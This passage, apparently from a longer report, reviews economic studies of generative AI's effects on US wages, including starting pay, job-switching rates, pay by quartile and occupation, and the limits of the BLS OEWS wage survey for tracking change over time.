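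Davis then allowed the effect of exposure on wage growth to vary with the premium. For each extra standard deviation of exposure, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower in an occupation with no experience premium, 0.05 points lower at the median premium, and 0.2 points higher at the 90th percentile of premiums. The first and second figures imply

$$\text{effect of exposure} \approx -0.28 + 0.00575P$$

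where $P$ is the premium in percent, so the effect turns positive at a premium of about 49%. The median estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate for occupations without a premium is clearly negative.

These effects are small. If they are annual rates, like those in Davis's comparison of all 205 occupations, a loss of 0.28 points a year adds up to less than 1% over three years. The pattern fits the idea that AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced staff, but strong demand for lawyers and underwriters, unrelated to AI, could also explain it.

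Davis's results are only indirect evidence about skill groups. Many high-skilled occupations have large experience premiums, so exposed professionals may have done better than exposed clerks. But the premium measures how much pay rises with experience, so a job that pays well from the start can have a small premium.

The payroll records point to smaller changes in pay than in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. This is plausible because cutting existing salaries is unpopular and hiring fewer people is easy. However, base pay would not reflect lost bonuses or reduced overtime, and the result doesn't cover part-time office staff.

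### Pay for new positions

If employers avoid cutting the pay of existing staff, any effect on wages should appear first among new hires. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) looked for this effect in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, using data on 138 million US workers from Revelio, a company that builds employment histories from online profiles. They scored each firm by the average AI exposure of its jobs in October 2022, then compared the least exposed fifth of firms with all the others.

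After ChatGPT's release, inflation-adjusted starting pay for new positions fell by 4.5% in the more exposed firms relative to the least exposed ones. It fell by 6.3% for junior positions and 5.9% for mid-level ones, while senior pay held steady or rose.

"Mid-level" here is a rank within a firm, so the 5.9% fall is not an estimate for middle-skilled occupations.

This version has two weaknesses. First, it assigns one score to everyone at a firm, so a cleaner at a software company counts as working for an exposed employer. Second, Azar and colleagues found that exposed firms had begun hiring people with less education for junior and mid-level positions, so some of the fall in pay could reflect this change in who was hired.

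#### A revised comparison

The August 2026 revision of *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) deals with both problems. It compares more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and year, and covers only industries that do mostly office work, such as information, finance and professional services. It also adds median hourly wages from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

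The table shows how much pay fell in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Latest year | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage of all employees (OEWS) | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay advertised in job postings (Revelio) | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions (Revelio) | 2026 | −10.8% |

The order makes sense because employers can change the wages they offer new hires much faster than the wages they pay all their workers. Neither data source shows an obvious pre-trend. Employment in the OEWS did not change detectably with exposure.

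Changes in the observable characteristics of new hires explain little of the decline in starting pay. The decline averages 5.8% over the years since ChatGPT's release, and about 5.5% when Azar and colleagues control for sex, race, college education and experience.

By 2026, starting pay in exposed jobs had fallen in relative terms by 7.5% at junior rank, 3.2% at mid-level and 1.8% at senior rank, though the senior estimate was not statistically significant. All three falls are smaller than the overall fall of 10.8%. An average cannot normally fall by more than every one of its parts unless the mix changes too. Exposed employers may have filled more of their new positions at lower ranks, but this explanation is uncertain because the December version found a falling share of junior positions at exposed firms. The estimates by rank also leave out top executives and use different weights, which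 might account for the difference.

The starting-pay data are partly estimates. Revelio's model predicts pay from the firm, job title, place and seniority, using job adverts, salary websites, visa applications and the Current Population Survey. The decline in advertised pay is reassuring because employers stated those amounts. However, several states began requiring pay ranges in job adverts during this period, so the mix of jobs with advertised pay changed.

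#### How well the decline withstands other explanations

Remote work seems to matter less for the pay estimates than for junior hiring. The estimates are similar with and without a control for it. Comparing occupations within a firm also removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm equally, such as higher borrowing costs.

The strictest comparisons are within a single occupation. For example, two banks might employ people in the same occupation but in different narrow specialties, one more exposed than the other. In these comparisons, the estimated fall in starting pay is more than 50% larger, which is evidence against explaining it by a general slump in an occupation such as programming. But the pay and exposure measures both rely on job titles. Revelio uses titles to predict pay, and titles also help determine a worker's specialty and therefore their exposure score. An error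 in how the model treats certain titles could affect both measures.

The OEWS estimate is less robust because its size depends on how occupations are weighted. Azar and colleagues weight them so that more and less exposed occupations are similar in remote work and broad type of job. The average decline since 2022 is 4.6% with their preferred weights, about 6.8% with an alternative version, and about 1.3% without weights. All three estimates are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

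Studies using other hourly data disagree on whether AI exposure is associated with higher or lower wages. Henseke and colleagues found a relative fall of about 2% in Britain. Makridis and Johnston compared industries within US states and found that hourly wages were about 1% higher for each standard deviation of exposure.

Starting pay in junior positions fell for workers in their twenties, in their thirties and over 40, with the largest estimated drop in the oldest group. In the payroll records, however, the employment shortfall is among the youngest workers. Older workers may still be able to get junior jobs, but at lower pay.

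### Fewer moves between employers

Pay can fall without job losses if workers have fewer good alternatives. Workers with no other job offer are less able to ask for a raise or leave, so an employer who knows this can pay them less.

Azar and colleagues found that workers in more exposed jobs had become less likely to leave their employer. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, the share leaving each year fell by 3.0 percentage points. Almost all of this drop came from moves to another job within 90 days, which fell by 2.8 points, or 29% of their earlier average. The share leaving for a longer period without work did not change significantly. This agrees with the payroll finding that the problem in exposed jobs is weak hiring rather than widespread layoffs.

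They also estimated that, in the most exposed fifth of their sample, 1% higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT's release but by only 2.9% afterward. Employers can therefore pay these workers less without losing as many of them as they would have before.

A standard model converts this into pay. Let $\eta$ be the percentage change in departures for a 1% change in pay. The gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and the wage, as a share of the wage, is then

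$$\nu = \frac{1}{2|\eta|}$$

For the most exposed fifth, the gap between the revenue a worker adds and the worker's wage rises from 9.7% to 17.0% of the wage. If a worker adds $50 an hour to revenue, the model's wage is $50/1.097, or $45.58, before ChatGPT and $50/1.170, or $42.74, afterward. The wage falls by about 6% with no change in the worker's productivity.

Azar and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration, because real employers also bargain, follow internal pay scales and compete on things other than wages. The researchers can't tell whether AI reduced demand for exposed work, made employers choosier or left workers with skills that don't transfer well. A hiring slump from another cause could also reduce moves between employers.

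Departures fell at every rank and age, but pay fell mostly in junior positions. Weaker outside options are therefore unlikely to be the only reason junior pay fell.

### An investment firm's estimate

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, matched 321 occupations in the OEWS to Anthropic's score of observed usage. They tracked mean annual pay in these occupations, adjusted for inflation, from 2015 to 2025. They report that pay in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7% less than in others after ChatGPT's arrival, with no significant change in employment.

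They also divided occupations into quartiles by their average pay before 2023. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Pay quartile | Relative change in real pay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −10.7% | −16.8% to −4.6% |
| Second | −5.7% | −14.2% to +2.8% |
| Third | −4.1% | −8.5% to +0.4% |
| Highest | −2.8% | −8.2% to +2.6% |

The second and third quartiles are the closest to middle-skilled work. Edlich and Slok report losses of 5.4% and 4.0% for these quartiles in their text, which differ slightly from the figures in the table of results. Neither loss is significant at the 5% level. The intervals for the second, third and highest quartiles overlap almost completely, so these data do not show that middle-paid workers lost more than the best-paid ones. Even the 7.9-point gap between the lowest and highest quartiles is slightly less than two standard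 errors.

#### What the 6.7% measures

Edlich and Slok's headline estimate probably does not come from a regression on a yes-or-no label for high exposure. They call an occupation highly exposed if its score is at least 0.5, and only 11 of the 321 occupations qualify. None of the 11 is blue-collar, yet the paper gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations. A regression on the label could not produce that estimate, because every blue-collar occupation would have the same label.

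The main regressions probably use the exposure score itself. In that case, 6.7% is the predicted difference in hourly wages between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1, and no occupation scores above 0.75. The eleven highly exposed occupations average 0.63 and the rest about 0.16, which implies a gap of around 3%. When Edlich and Slok moved the cutoff, the estimate was 1.9% at 0.4 and 1.7% at 0.6, and the second was not statistically significant. These results suggest a loss of perhaps 2% or 3%.

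The estimate of a 24.3% loss in service occupations deserves even less weight. Medical transcriptionist is the only one of the eleven occupations in the usual service group, and transcriptionists' real pay fell 1.5% between 2022 and 2024, according to the paper's appendix. Edlich and Slok also advise caution about this result.

#### Clerical and professional occupations one by one

The appendix lists each occupation's change in employment and real pay from 2022 to 2024, so it is more useful than the headline for comparing skill groups.

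| Occupation | Usage score | Employment | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Secretaries (general) | 0.45 | −4.9% | +2.2% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.31 | −6.1% | +2.2% |
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
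| Accountants and auditors | 0.35 | +3.3% | +0.4% |

In the four clerical occupations, employment fell while real pay rose. In Autor and Thompson's theory, this happens when technology takes over the easy tasks. It would also happen if the lowest-paid clerks lost their jobs, or if employers had to raise wages to keep staff in a tight labor market, so the pattern alone does not show which explanation is right.

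Employment and pay changed differently across the professional occupations, so averaging programmers with financial analysts would hide what happened to each. Programmers lost both jobs and pay, which suggests falling demand. Employment of financial analysts grew substantially while their pay stayed flat.

These figures also help explain the large loss in the lowest pay quartile. Pay in restaurants and other low-paid, in-person work rose unusually fast after the pandemic. A customer service representative whose real wage rose by 2.6% could still have gained less than a waiter, and that difference would appear in the regression as a loss associated with exposure.

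### Limits of the federal wage survey

The hourly result in the revised Azar study and all of Edlich and Slok's pay results come from the OEWS, which BLS designed for comparing occupations at a single point in time. BLS says in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not encourage using the data to study changes over time.

The main reason is that each year's estimates combine six rounds of data collected over three years. The May 2023 estimates, for example, include rounds from November 2020 to May 2023, and only the last round came after ChatGPT's release. The May 2024 estimates include three rounds from after the release, and the May 2025 estimates include five.

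BLS uses a model to adjust older wage data to the current date, but sudden changes still show up only gradually. Suppose pay in an exposed occupation fell by 6% in December 2022 and the adjustment captured none of it. The survey would show a total fall of about 1% by May 2023, 3% by May 2024 and 5% by May 2025. In practice, the adjustment would probably capture some of the change sooner.

The survey's delay would make it understate a recent fall in pay, so the delay is not a reason to dismiss the negative results. But their timing is puzzling. If pay in exposed occupations were falling steadily, the delay should have made Azar and colleagues' OEWS estimate more negative in 2025. Instead, it went from −6.7% in 2024 to −4.9% in 2025, though the two figures may differ only by chance.

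Other changes in the survey data could also create a false effect. BLS began moving to a new occupational classification in 2019 and finished in 2021, when it also introduced a new method of filling in data for firms that did not respond or were not sampled. Fewer employers answered the survey in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. These changes all occurred in the "before" period of both studies.

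A changed classification matters most if it affects exposed occupations more than others. Data scientists, for instance, are among Edlich and Slok's 321 occupations but have no separate figures before 2021. The paper has 235 fewer observations than it would if every occupation appeared in all eleven years, so some occupations have data for fewer years than others. Azar and colleagues handle this better by converting the data to a common classification and keeping only combinations of occupation and industry that appear every year, but they cannot undo the pooling of three years of data or the new estimation method.

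BLS also excludes the self-employed from the OEWS and bonuses from its definition of wages. The survey doesn't record workers' education or age, so researchers using it alone can't check whether an occupation's pay changed because the mix of workers changed.

### Comparing middle-skilled and high-skilled pay

The table shows what each study measured. For most occupations, BLS calculates the annual wage by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, so Edlich and Slok's annual figures largely reflect hourly wages.

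| Study | Measure of pay | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns | Hourly wages in 2024 | Occupations by type of AI use |
| Davis | Weekly pay by industry, wage growth by occupation | Occupations by experience premium |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay | Age groups and exposure quintiles |
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly wages, advertised pay, starting pay | Ranks and ages |
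| Edlich and Slok | Annual wages based mainly on hourly pay | Pay quartiles and occupation groups |

Only Edlich and Slok come close to comparing middle-skilled with high-skilled occupations directly. Besides their estimates by pay quartile, they estimate a relative wage loss of 7.3% for sales and office occupations and 4.0% for management and professional ones. The difference is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Both percentages probably compare an exposure score of 0 with a score of 1, so the difference between real occupations would be smaller.

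Research on earlier AI also lacks separate hourly wage estimates for middle-skilled and high-skilled occupations, because the European data record only pay ranks and Huang's hourly estimate combines skill groups. The OEWS records hourly wages for both clerks and skilled tradespeople, so researchers could use it to compare exposed and unexposed middle-skilled jobs.
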